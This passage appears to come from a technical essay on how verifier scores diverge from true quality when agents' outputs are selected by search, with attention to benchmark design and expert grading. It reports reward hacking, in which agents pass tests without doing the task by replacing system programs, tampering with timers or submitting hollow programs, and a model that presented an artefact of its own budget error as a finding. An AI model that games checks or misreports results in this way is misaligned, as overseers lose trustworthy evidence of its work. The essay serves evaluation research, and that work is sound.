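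In *Terminal Wrench*, the largest attempt to find such weaknesses, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which agents work in a computer terminal. They added an instruction to look for ways of passing the tests without doing the task, and ran more than 40,000 trials. Agents cheated successfully at least once on 395 tasks. After further trials, manual spot checks and automatic classification, the researchers confirmed 331 tasks (18%) as hackable. The share ranged from 12.9% to 24.0% across benchmarks. More trials or stronger models would probably reveal more hackable tasks.

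Their data also allow a rough estimate of specificity under attack. The last round, on the narrowed set of tasks, produced 3,632 successful hacks, 1,441 attempts that earned no reward and 1,216 legitimate solutions. Excluding the legitimate solutions, the tests accepted 72% of attempts, a specificity of about 28%. An agent that wasn't told to cheat would cheat far less often, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate can return a hack even if its pool contains only one successful hack.

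According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), the maintainers of Terminal Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review. The benchmark's version is therefore part of the result, because G measured on the old tasks is a different quantity from G measured on the new ones.

### When people grade the work

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* compares test results with maintainers' judgement. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. After an adjustment for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests. Averaged over five models, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the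 test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that these projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw 34% into 50%. Without this adjustment, the difference is 35 points.

Wrong code explains only part of the difference. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. If V is the probability that a patch works, the style rejections shouldn't count toward the gap. The experimenter should ask reviewers to give a reason with each verdict, as METR did, and count only rejections made for reasons that bear on what V predicts.

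METR's maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found valid ones on only one of 27 issues. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, though they seem to conflict. With only 27 issues, the 95% interval for that share runs up to about 19%, and a flawed test does harm only when an agent submits a correct patch that the test rejects.

FrontierCode has maintainers write down their standards in advance. More than 20 of them spent over 40 hours on each task, dividing their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less important quality criteria. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. In one task, the agent has to send all warnings through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The program behaves correctly, but the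 solution fails a blocker because it would break if someone later changed where warnings go.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds criteria for thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one function and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The difference between their scores grew from 10 points to 28, but the tasks also became larger, so the stricter criteria may not be the main reason.

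Once written criteria exist, they can grade thousands of runs, which is a great advantage for search experiments. But they can only catch faults that somebody foresaw. To anticipate more faults, Lu and colleagues ask each task's author to write a bad solution that might pass, a valid one that differs from the reference, and four more that should land at different points on the scale. They report 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe these errors in one place as false positives and in another as misclassifications of every kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the intermediate version, ends with the verdict "Not enough info". Of the eight new Epoch AI benchmark reviews that Mantell and Stewart (2026) list in *The Epoch Brief*, one ended in "Verified", three in "Flawed" and four without enough information to decide.

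Epoch AI has also graded agents' work by hand. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the organisation, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and held the results to the standard for employees. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The same outputs can have a G of 65% if G is the share of criteria met, or 0% if G is the share of tasks accepted without revision, so the experimenter has to choose the definition that matches V.

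In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, and 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check might confirm that the report exists and that its numbers agree with the logs, but it takes an expert who understands the experiment to notice that the finding is an artefact of the small token budget.

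Hong (2026) found in a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score therefore can't replace grading the work itself.

### Six sources of gold labels

| Source | Main cost | What it can certify | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
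| Expert review | Hours for every run | The work is good enough to use | Faults buried in a long output; differences between reviewers |
| Maintainers' decisions | Hours for every patch, or 40 or more per task for written criteria | The project would accept the change | Faults that show only when the code runs; personal taste |
| Parity with a reference program | Building the comparison; very little per run | The same behaviour on the inputs tried | Bugs in the reference; inputs nobody tried |
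| Recomputation outside the sandbox | A clean machine and a second execution | The reported result is real | A real result that answers the wrong question |
| Formal proof | An exact specification, and a proof for each program | The program meets the specification on every input it covers | Whatever the specification leaves out |
| Panel of judging models | Model fees | Several models found no fault | Mistakes that the models share |

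**Parity** works best when the task is to reproduce something. One SWE-Marathon task is to write a new version of a tool that analyses Java code, and the grader compares its answers with the existing tool's in 68,186 tests, more than any human reviewer could check. But the reference also needs an audit. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because reviewers had found mistakes in unusual cases. In one project, an auditing agent found a security hole in the merged code.

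**Recomputation** means moving the submitted program or data off the agent's machine and producing the result again. It would defeat several of the tricks in *Terminal Wrench*, such as replacing a system program (428 trials) or tampering with timers and counters (236 trials), because these depend on the tests running in an environment the agent controls. It would catch few cases of the most common trick, submitting a program that passes the tests but contains no real logic (2,243 of the 3,632 hacks), because most such programs would pass on a clean machine too.

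**Formal proof** gives the strongest guarantee but covers the fewest tasks. A proof checker can certify that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list also meets that specification. Few agent tasks come with a complete specification, and writing one for a payments service might take longer than building the service.

**Panels of models** are the only source here that is both cheap and applicable to almost any task. As noted earlier, though, nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The reward models in Wang and colleagues' study also overrated answers from generators of their own family, so the panel should exclude the generator's own model. Judges do better when they can check evidence. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the source files and tools to check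 the claims in its own ten attempts at an office task. The model chose better attempts than judges that only read the candidates, on all five benchmarks and with both models tested.

Combining sources helps if their errors differ. For some SWE-Marathon tasks, an ordinary test suite and an agent that operates the finished application both assign a score, and the lower score counts. Suppose two pass-or-fail checks each have 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, with independent errors. Requiring a pass on both raises specificity to 99% and lowers sensitivity to about 90%, whereas a second check that makes the same mistakes as the first would change neither.

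### Measuring agreement between graders

The usual way to find out whether a label is reproducible is to have two graders label the same outputs without consulting each other. Raw agreement can mislead when most outputs get the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. If two graders each accept 90% of outputs and agree on 84%, chance would already produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so κ is only 0.11. With the same 84% agreement and acceptance rates of 50%, κ is 0.68.

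Kappa therefore changes with G, even if the graders stay equally careful. In an experiment where G changes with N and H, it is clearer to report how often the second grader accepts what the first accepted, and how often the second rejects what the first rejected. In the example with κ = 0.11, these figures are 91% and 20%. The graders rarely agree on which outputs are bad, and those outputs determine specificity. For rubric scores, it also helps to report the average difference between two graders' scores on the same output.

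METR's 68% is a measurement of this kind, since it compares a maintainer's decision today with the decision made years ago to merge the patch. The level of agreement between OpenAI's two reviews also depends heavily on how agreement is defined. The engineers and the agent-based review both found SWE-Bench Pro badly flawed, but when the agents had assigned a category of flaw, the engineers' judgement overlapped with it in only 74% of cases.

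However, agreement does not prove that a label is correct. Zhang, Han and colleagues split the reports of ten runs by Claude Opus 4.8 into claims and compared each claim with an expert rubric. When all ten runs gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the runs differed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. These were attempts by one model, not labels from ten graders, but graders who share a model, a training course or a misleading task description could also agree on errors. To detect such shared errors, the experimenter has to include some outputs whose correct label is known for certain.

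### Correcting G for label error

Once sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra removes their effect on average. Let q be the observed share of selected outputs that the gold check accepts, and let g be the share that are actually correct. The accepted outputs consist of correct ones that the check accepts and wrong ones that it lets through:

q = g · sensitivity + (1 − g) · (1 − specificity).

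Solving for g gives

g = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With an observed rate of 60%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, it gives 0.50/0.85, or 59%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in this example, so label error barely changes the result.

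If a heavier search lowers specificity to 70%, the same observed rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of 0.30/0.65, or 46%. The table adds invented verifier scores to show the effect on the gap.

| N | V | Observed G | Specificity | Corrected G | Observed gap | Corrected gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 90% | 59% | 10 points | 11 points |
| 64 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 46% | 20 points | 34 points |

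G fell by 13 points, but an experimenter who used the uncorrected labels, or who corrected both rows with the specificity measured at N = 1, would report that it had levelled off.

Specificity can fall like this even if the gold check doesn't change, because it is an average over the wrong outputs that reach the check, and selection changes which ones do. Suppose the check rejects 95% of ordinary failures but only 20% of failures that look right on the surface. If 7% of the wrong submissions look right, specificity is about 90%. If the same appearances fool the verifier and selection raises the share of these failures to a third, specificity drops to 70%.

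Task length can have a similar effect. A reviewer with two hours will probably find a smaller share of the faults in a 5,000-line submission than in a 50-line one, which lowers specificity. Long tasks also leave more room for correct solutions that differ from the reference, which lowers sensitivity. Label error therefore has to be estimated at each N and each H, rather than once in a pilot at N = 1 on short tasks.

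METR's division by 0.68 is the same formula with the specificity set to 100%, which assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 5% of bad patches, a raw 34% would become 46% instead of 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 81%. Over that range, a raw 34% could become anything from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

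In general, the correction makes the estimate less precise. Writing J for sensitivity + specificity − 1, the variance of g is approximately

[Var(q) + g² · Var(sensitivity) + (1 − g)² · Var(specificity)] / J².

Suppose that in the N = 64 row, q is estimated from 400 outputs, the sensitivity from 50 correct outputs and the specificity from 50 wrong ones. The observed 60% then has a standard error of 2.4 points, and the corrected 46% has one of about 7. About 60% of the corrected figure's variance comes from the specificity estimate. If the formula gives a negative value, the specificity was most likely measured on a different kind of output than the one under study.

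### Where to spend the expert hours

There is a way to get more from the same reviews. If the experts look at a random sample of the selected outputs in each combination of N and H, the experimenter doesn't need sensitivity and specificity at all. Let a be the share of accepted outputs that the experts find correct, and b the share of rejected outputs that they find correct. Then

G = q · a + (1 − q) · b.

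Suppose the automatic check accepts 60% of 400 selected outputs. Experts review 75 of the accepted outputs and find 55 correct, then review 25 of the rejected ones and find one correct. The estimate of G is 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.04, or 46%. Its standard error is about 4 points, well below the 7 points above, which also took 100 reviews. Accepted outputs get more reviews because they are more numerous and their true quality is less certain.

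A plan for a whole experiment could look like this:

1. At each N and H, collect only the outputs that the verifier selected. The candidates it passed over affect neither V nor G, so expert time on them can wait until someone wants to estimate the selection shortfall.
2. Run the cheap automatic check on all of them.
3. Split the outputs by the result of that check, and split the accepted ones again by verifier score. Draw the review sample at random within each group.
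4. Review a larger fraction of the accepted outputs with very high verifier scores, since a search is most likely to have found an exploit there. Weight each group by its true size when computing G.
5. Hide N, the verifier score and the automatic result from the reviewers, and mix the outputs from all settings together.
6. Add some outputs of known quality. Work that a project has already accepted tests the reviewers' sensitivity, and work with a planted fault tests their specificity. If either is poor, apply the correction to the experts' own labels.
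7. Give about a fifth of the outputs to a second reviewer and settle disagreements with a third.

The fourth step needs the weighting because otherwise a sample of suspicious outputs would make G look worse than it is. If the same patch wins at both N = 16 and N = 64, one review can cover both.

The review budget can be split unevenly. Four values of N and three task lengths H make twelve combinations. With 600 reviews, the four extreme combinations (smallest and largest N, shortest and longest H) could get 100 each and the other eight could get 25 each. At two hours per review, this would take 1,200 hours, not counting second reviews. The standard error of G would be about 4 points for the extreme combinations and 8 points for the others.

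Even this budget allows only a rough estimate of whether selection does more harm on longer tasks. The estimate is the change in G from N = 1 to N = 64 on long tasks minus the same change on short tasks. It combines four estimates, so its standard error is about 8 points if they are independent, and an effect would have to reach roughly 16 points to be distinguishable from noise. Using the same tasks at every N should reduce the error, because differences in difficulty between tasks then partly cancel.

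## Varying the number of candidates

Once gold labels are available, the simplest experiment keeps the task length H fixed and varies only N. A single pool of 64 candidates per task gives an estimate at every N from 1 to 64, whereas drawing fresh candidates for each of N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 would take 127 per task.

### One pool for the whole curve

1. For each task, draw M candidates independently, with the same prompt and settings.
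2. Score all of them with the verifier and with the gold check.
3. Sort them by verifier score and number them from i = 1 (lowest) to i = M (highest).
4. For each n up to M, average the gold scores, giving candidate i the weight C(i−1, n−1)/C(M, n).
5. Average the results over tasks.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The weights come from imagining that the search had drawn only n of the M candidates, which it could do in C(M, n) ways. Candidate i wins a draw if it is included and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 candidates below it, which happens in C(i−1, n−1) draws. The weighted average therefore equals the average over every possible draw.

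Suppose M = 4 and the gold labels, from the lowest verifier score to the highest, are 0, 1, 1, 0.

| n | Weights, lowest to highest | Verifier's choice | Random choice | Perfect choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Applying the same weights to the verifier scores gives V, and subtracting G from V gives the gap. If several candidates tie on verifier score, as often happens with test suites, each one's gold score should be replaced by the group's average, which has the same effect as breaking ties at random.

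The method requires that a candidate's score not depend on the rest of the pool. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested one selector that breaks this rule by picking the patch most similar to all the others. With such a selector, the experimenter must draw random subsets and rescore the candidates within each. The weights also don't work for a search that selects among steps, because a different choice at step 3 leads to different candidates at step 4. That kind of search needs separate runs at every N.

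### The right end of the curve

At n = M only one draw is possible, so the estimate of G uses just one candidate per task. In a large pool, the estimate at n effectively averages about 2M/n − 1 candidates per task, which is 3 at n = M/2 and 19 at n = M/10. In the example above, a single overrated candidate causes the entire drop from 0.5 to 0.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with a true G of 50% at the largest n. If M equals that n, the random draw of candidates alone gives G a standard error of 5 points. With ten times as many candidates, the error is just over 1 point. Neighbouring points on the curve use mostly the same candidates, so the curve looks smooth even when it is wrong. Resampling the tasks with replacement many times, and recomputing the whole curve each time, is a better guide to the noise than the curve's smoothness. To find the best N, the experimenter should choose it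 on half of the tasks and report G on the other half, because the highest point of a noisy curve tends to be too high.

Not every candidate in a large pool needs a gold label. With M = 64, the 20 highest-scoring candidates carry 96% of the weight at n = 8 and even more at larger n. If gold labels are expensive, they can go to these candidates first and then to a small random sample of the rest, to estimate G at n = 1.

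Extending the curve beyond M by fitting a formula is risky. Iyengar fitted a power law to 32 samples per task and used it to predict success with up to 8,192 samples, using a simulated verifier that accepts some wrong answers. The predictions were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, because the power law kept rising after the real curve had levelled off. A model that included the verifier's error rates was off by 1.9 points. But the power law was better at predicting the success of the top-scoring patch among up to 16 agent runs (off by 1.6 points, against 3.3).

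### Three lines on one plot

G is easier to interpret on a plot that also shows random choice and perfect choice. Random choice is a flat line at G(1). Perfect choice is coverage, which for a task with c correct candidates in the pool of M is 1 − C(M−c, n)/C(M, n). The benefit of selection is the height of G above the random line, and the selection shortfall is its distance below the coverage line.

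Plotting coverage alone can be misleading. For a small Llama model on mathematics problems, Iyengar reports 98% coverage with 10,000 samples, but the answer chosen by majority vote was right only about 43% of the time. Conversely, a reader who sees only the verifier's line can't tell whether G is flat because the generator is producing no better candidates.

### Resampling until the tests pass

The study by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, mentioned earlier for its limit on resampling, remains the most thorough measurement of these curves for a pass-or-fail verifier. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. The verifier was each exercise's original tests, and the gold label came from the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each exercise and model, they collected at least 200 programs on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP. They dropped exercises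 where any program passed the larger suite but failed the original tests, so the verifier never rejects a correct program in the remaining data.

Programs that passed the tests were more often false positives when weaker models wrote them. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. For many of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. Resampling can't raise accuracy above that share, so these models couldn't match GPT-4o by resampling, even with unlimited attempts.

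Iyengar analysed the same programs and found that stronger models have higher false-positive rates, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result because Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, while theirs is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against only 5% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

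**When false positives carry a cost.** A wrong program that passes the tests may do more harm than no program at all. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct submission a value of 1, each false positive a value of −c, and each exercise without a passing program a value of 0. They tried c = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 with up to 200 attempts, averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the same samples. If a pass counts as V = 1, the average value of a submission is

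G − c · (V − G),

so c is the penalty on the gap.

At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four plotted models. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The study is best known for these falling curves, which fall because false positives accumulate faster than correct programs. They don't show G falling, because more attempts never reduce the number of correct submissions as long as the search stops at the first pass.

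A simplified model in the study's appendix shows why. It treats 58% of the exercises as easy and 42% as hard. Llama 3.1 8B writes a correct program 87% of the time on the easy exercises and 13% of the time on the hard ones. A quarter of wrong programs pass. The rows below are calculated from these figures.

| Attempts allowed | New passes that are correct | G | Gap | Value at c = 1 | Value at c = 4 |
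| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 58% | 64.4% | 17.2% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 42% | 67.2% | 21.1% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| Unlimited | falls to 37% | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

Resampling can't change the false-positive rate on any single task, but the average rate can still rise with the number of attempts because the easy tasks drop out first. In this model, a passing program is correct 96% of the time on the easy exercises and 37% of the time on the hard ones. The easy ones make up 58% of the exercises at the first attempt, but only 17% of those still without a pass at the second and 3% at the third.

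The model also gives a stopping rule. Another attempt is worthwhile only if more than c/(1 + c) of the new passes are correct, a threshold of 50% at c = 1 and 80% at c = 4.

The false-positive rate rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference. At low penalties, the models with the gradual rise could use many more attempts.

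All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the exercises are single functions that no longer challenge leading models, so it matters little in practice now which models could match GPT-4o in 2024. The mechanism still applies wherever tasks differ in difficulty and tests miss some errors, but the size of its effect has to be measured again for each combination of model, tasks and tests.

### Step-guided search in mathematics

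Results differ when the verifier also steers the search. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems), using two 7-billion-parameter models as generators. They tested two types of verifier, one that estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer and one that was a process reward model. Beam search generated eight possible next steps for each partial solution it kept.

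With one finished solution on GSM8K, step-guided search using the process reward model was more than 20 points ahead of a single ordinary sample. The lead was gone by 16 finished solutions, and at 32 the search was about 5 points behind repeated sampling. On MATH with the other verifier, repeated sampling took the lead at 4 solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. Search also fell further behind on harder problems. For one generator, its deficit grew from 3 points on the easiest level of MATH to 24 on the hardest.

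Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which rose with the number of solutions under both methods, but faster under repeated sampling. These figures therefore show search falling behind repeated sampling, not answers getting worse with more search. Coverage also assumes a perfect final choice, so repeated sampling gets credit for correct answers that a real verifier might never pick.

A separate experiment in the same study comes closer to showing an absolute decline. The search always kept eight partial solutions while the number of candidates at each step grew. On MATH and on a harder test with unfamiliar problems, the extra candidates did not improve the search's coverage and sometimes lowered it, which is a much more worrying result.

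Yu and colleagues traced most failures to the verifier. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of several sampled continuations (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the verifier had discarded every valid candidate at some step. As they raised the number of first-step candidates to 256, more problems had a valid one, but the verifier's success at keeping one levelled off or fell. This label can be wrong, because a continuation can reach the right answer by luck and a sound partial solution can fail in every sample. But the pattern agrees with the greedy-search analysis described earlier, in which more candidates also mean more chances for a false high score.

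### Where wider search lowers accuracy

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of the final answer and found stronger evidence of a decline. Their main generator was a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, and their verifier was a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. They used the verifier on MATH, which resembles its training data, and on four benchmarks outside that data. Beam search kept five partial solutions and considered five next steps for each.

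| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights and Knaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary sample | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Beam search, top-scoring solution | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Beam search, vote among the five | 78.4% | 41.1% | 62.1% | 46.7% | 56.6% |
| 25 ordinary samples, vote weighted by score | 80.5% | 43.6% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 56.2% |

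On the last three benchmarks, which cover science, common sense and logic puzzles, taking the beam's top-scoring solution was worse than drawing one sample without a verifier. The 11-point loss on ScienceQA is an average over five repetitions on 500 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Fadeeva and colleagues also increased the number of solutions and the number of candidates per step together, from 1 to 8. Accuracy began to fall at about 5 on OlympiadBench and 3 on ScienceQA, while beam search stayed competitive on MATH. These turning points are rough because each curve uses only 100 questions. Still, the pattern matches Dalal and colleagues' limit n̂, which suggests that accuracy starts to fall with less search when the scorer is noisier.

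The third row of the table shows that beam search with a vote among its five finished solutions did better than a single sample on every benchmark. It also did slightly better than a vote among five ordinary samples, which reached 59.0% on ScienceQA. So the beam often contained right answers, and much of the loss came from using the score to choose among the solutions.

One of the study's examples shows how a poor solution can get a high score. On a problem about a sequence of numbers, the beam search wrote out one term after another. Each line was correct and scored 1.000, but none brought the solution closer. A verifier that checks only whether a step is correct can't penalise correct steps that make no progress. When the search instead used a predictor of whether the solution would eventually succeed, accuracy on ScienceQA rose from 44.8% to 64.8%, and the search generated about 40% less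 text.

The method that gives the paper its name accepts a proposed step with a probability that depends on both scores, builds five solutions this way, and takes a vote. Like the soft selection that helped in the robot experiments with damaged simulators, it uses the verifier's scores without always choosing the highest. At its best setting, its accuracy averaged 63.1% over the five benchmarks, compared with 60.7% for the best beam search. Three of its four settings beat every other method on average, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best setting afterwards.

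### Where selection among software agents' runs keeps helping

Results for whole-run selection on software tasks are more encouraging. Raghavendra and colleagues ran two agents 16 times on each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each repository and wrote a checklist for a good fix, and GPT-5 graded every patch against it. The verifier score is the weighted share of checklist items that the patch meets. The models couldn't see the reference fix, the repository's history or the tests that decide the gold label, so the verifier score is properly separate from that label.

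An earlier study, *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), compared two kinds of verifier on the same benchmark. One ran tests written by a second agent, and the other was a model trained to predict success from the record of the run. Each levelled off at 42% to 43%. The tests often failed to separate good patches from bad ones, and what the agent had written about its own work could sway the trained model. The two combined reached 49.4% with 16 runs and 51.0% with 26.

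| Agent and verifier | Runs | One run | Verifier's choice | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, checklist | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder, checklist | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Jain and colleagues, R2E-Gym-32B, combined verifier | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |

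For Qwen3-32B, the checklist's success rate kept improving up to 16 runs. The four other verifiers that Raghavendra and colleagues tried also beat random choice, but reached only 33% to 37% with that agent. Some of the checklist's advantage may come from the models behind it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are much stronger than the agents they judged and might have been able to fix many of the issues themselves. The results don't show how well an agent's own model would do as its verifier.

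*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper rise, from 55.0% with one run to 68.2% with eight. However, its verifier is a model that predicts the outcome of the grading tests, and its input includes those tests and the reference patch, so it is not independent of the gold label and cannot be used on a new bug whose fix is unknown. Two other verifiers, choosing among the same runs, are a better guide to ordinary use. They reached 59.4% and 59.6% with eight runs. One levelled off at about five runs, and the other fluctuated after three.

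A verifier that can reject every candidate needs a threshold that changes with the number of candidates. Iyengar found that when the R2E-Gym agent ran only once, submitting its patch only if the verifier scored it at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected some correct patches, and there was no second run to replace them. The best policy was to use no threshold for one run, a lenient threshold for two runs, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

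### What separates the rising curves from the falling ones

G at large N depends on the candidates with the highest scores. As N grows, G rises as long as these candidates are correct more often than those ranked just below them, and falls once they are correct less often. An average measure of verifier quality can miss this because it also counts errors in the middle of the ranking, which hardly affect G at large N. A more useful check is to group the pooled candidates by their rank within each task and plot the share that are correct in each group.

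In the software study, the checklist scores at least roughly passed this check. Patches that passed the gold tests mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing patches scored across a wide range, often around 0.4 to 0.5. In the ScienceQA experiment, by contrast, the top-scoring solutions were right less often than ordinary samples.

Fadeeva and colleagues' study provides the clearest evidence on the cause, because it changed the subject but kept the generator, verifier and search the same. The search helped on math, the verifier's home subject, but hurt on science questions. If repeated selection were enough to cause a decline, results should have fallen more on MATH, where ordinary solutions averaged 8.4 steps, than on ScienceQA, where they averaged 3.0. A mismatch between the verifier and the subject is the more likely cause, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as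 multiple-choice answers.

How the search uses the scores also matters. With the same verifier, going from 5 to 25 ordinary samples and taking a weighted vote raised accuracy on all five benchmarks, including those where beam search did harm. Sampling whole answers doesn't change the generator's behaviour, and a vote limits the influence of any single overrated answer. Beam search has neither advantage, and its five solutions were also much more alike. But the comparison changes both when selection happens and how the final answer is chosen, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The software studies pick the single top-scoring run without a vote, and their curves still rise, so a vote isn't necessary when the verifier's highest scores are reliable.

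The software curves also stop early, so they can't rule out the rare, top-scoring exploits described earlier. If one run in 200 contained such an exploit, selection among 16 runs would return it on only 8% of tasks, and gains on other tasks could easily hide that loss.

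## Varying the length of the task

To study the effect of task length, the experimenter keeps N fixed and compares tasks of different H. This is harder than varying N, where one large pool of candidates is enough for the whole curve, because longer tasks usually also have different requirements, tests and ways to cheat. Task length can also be measured in several ways.

### What to count as length

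| Measure | Fixed before the run? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps the agent takes | No | Includes detours, retries and early stops |
| Tokens | No | Depends on the software around the model |
| Fewest steps needed | Yes | Someone has to find a near-optimal solution |
| Lines of code in a reference solution | Yes | Ignores how closely the parts depend on each other |
| Number of chained subtasks | Yes | Subtasks may differ in kind and difficulty |
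| Time a skilled person needs | Yes | Mixes length with difficulty, and estimates are rough |

The number of steps taken is easy to log, but it goes up when the agent makes mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. One agent in their examples asked the wrong person where a repository was and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An experimenter who sorts runs by steps taken will therefore find more failures among the long ones, even if task length doesn't cause failures.

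Token counts have the same problem, and they also depend on how the scaffold (the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its history) handles that history. In Desai and colleagues' multi-hour software tasks, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per attempt with one scaffold and 4.8 million with another. About 99.5% of all tokens were input, mostly old history that the scaffold sent again with every call. Conversely, *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that a scaffold that summarises aggressively can fit a long task into a short context.

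The fixed measures avoid this. HORIZON, a benchmark that Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduce in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, defines length as the fewest actions an ideal agent needs to finish the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight actions, regardless of how many a real agent takes. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) counts the actions in the best available reference solution.

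Human time is the best-known measure of task length. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the result as a measure of difficulty, which makes it awkward to use for varying length. A subtle bug that takes two hours to find and a routine conversion of forty files could count as equally long.

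Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the models' estimated horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), an expert's advance estimates averaged 12.5 hours per task, but analysts took more than 18. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human time from how well models perform. That saves money, but it would make a length experiment circular, because tasks that models fail would count as long.

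For the coding agent, the number of required subtasks is probably the most useful choice of H.

### Why length may not be the cause

Longer tasks tend to be harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, groups its tasks by how long a skilled person would need. Of the tasks under 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard for agents, compared with 76.3% of those over two hours. If the visible tests are easy to satisfy at every length, harder tasks lower the ground-truth score G but not the verifier score V, so the gap grows.

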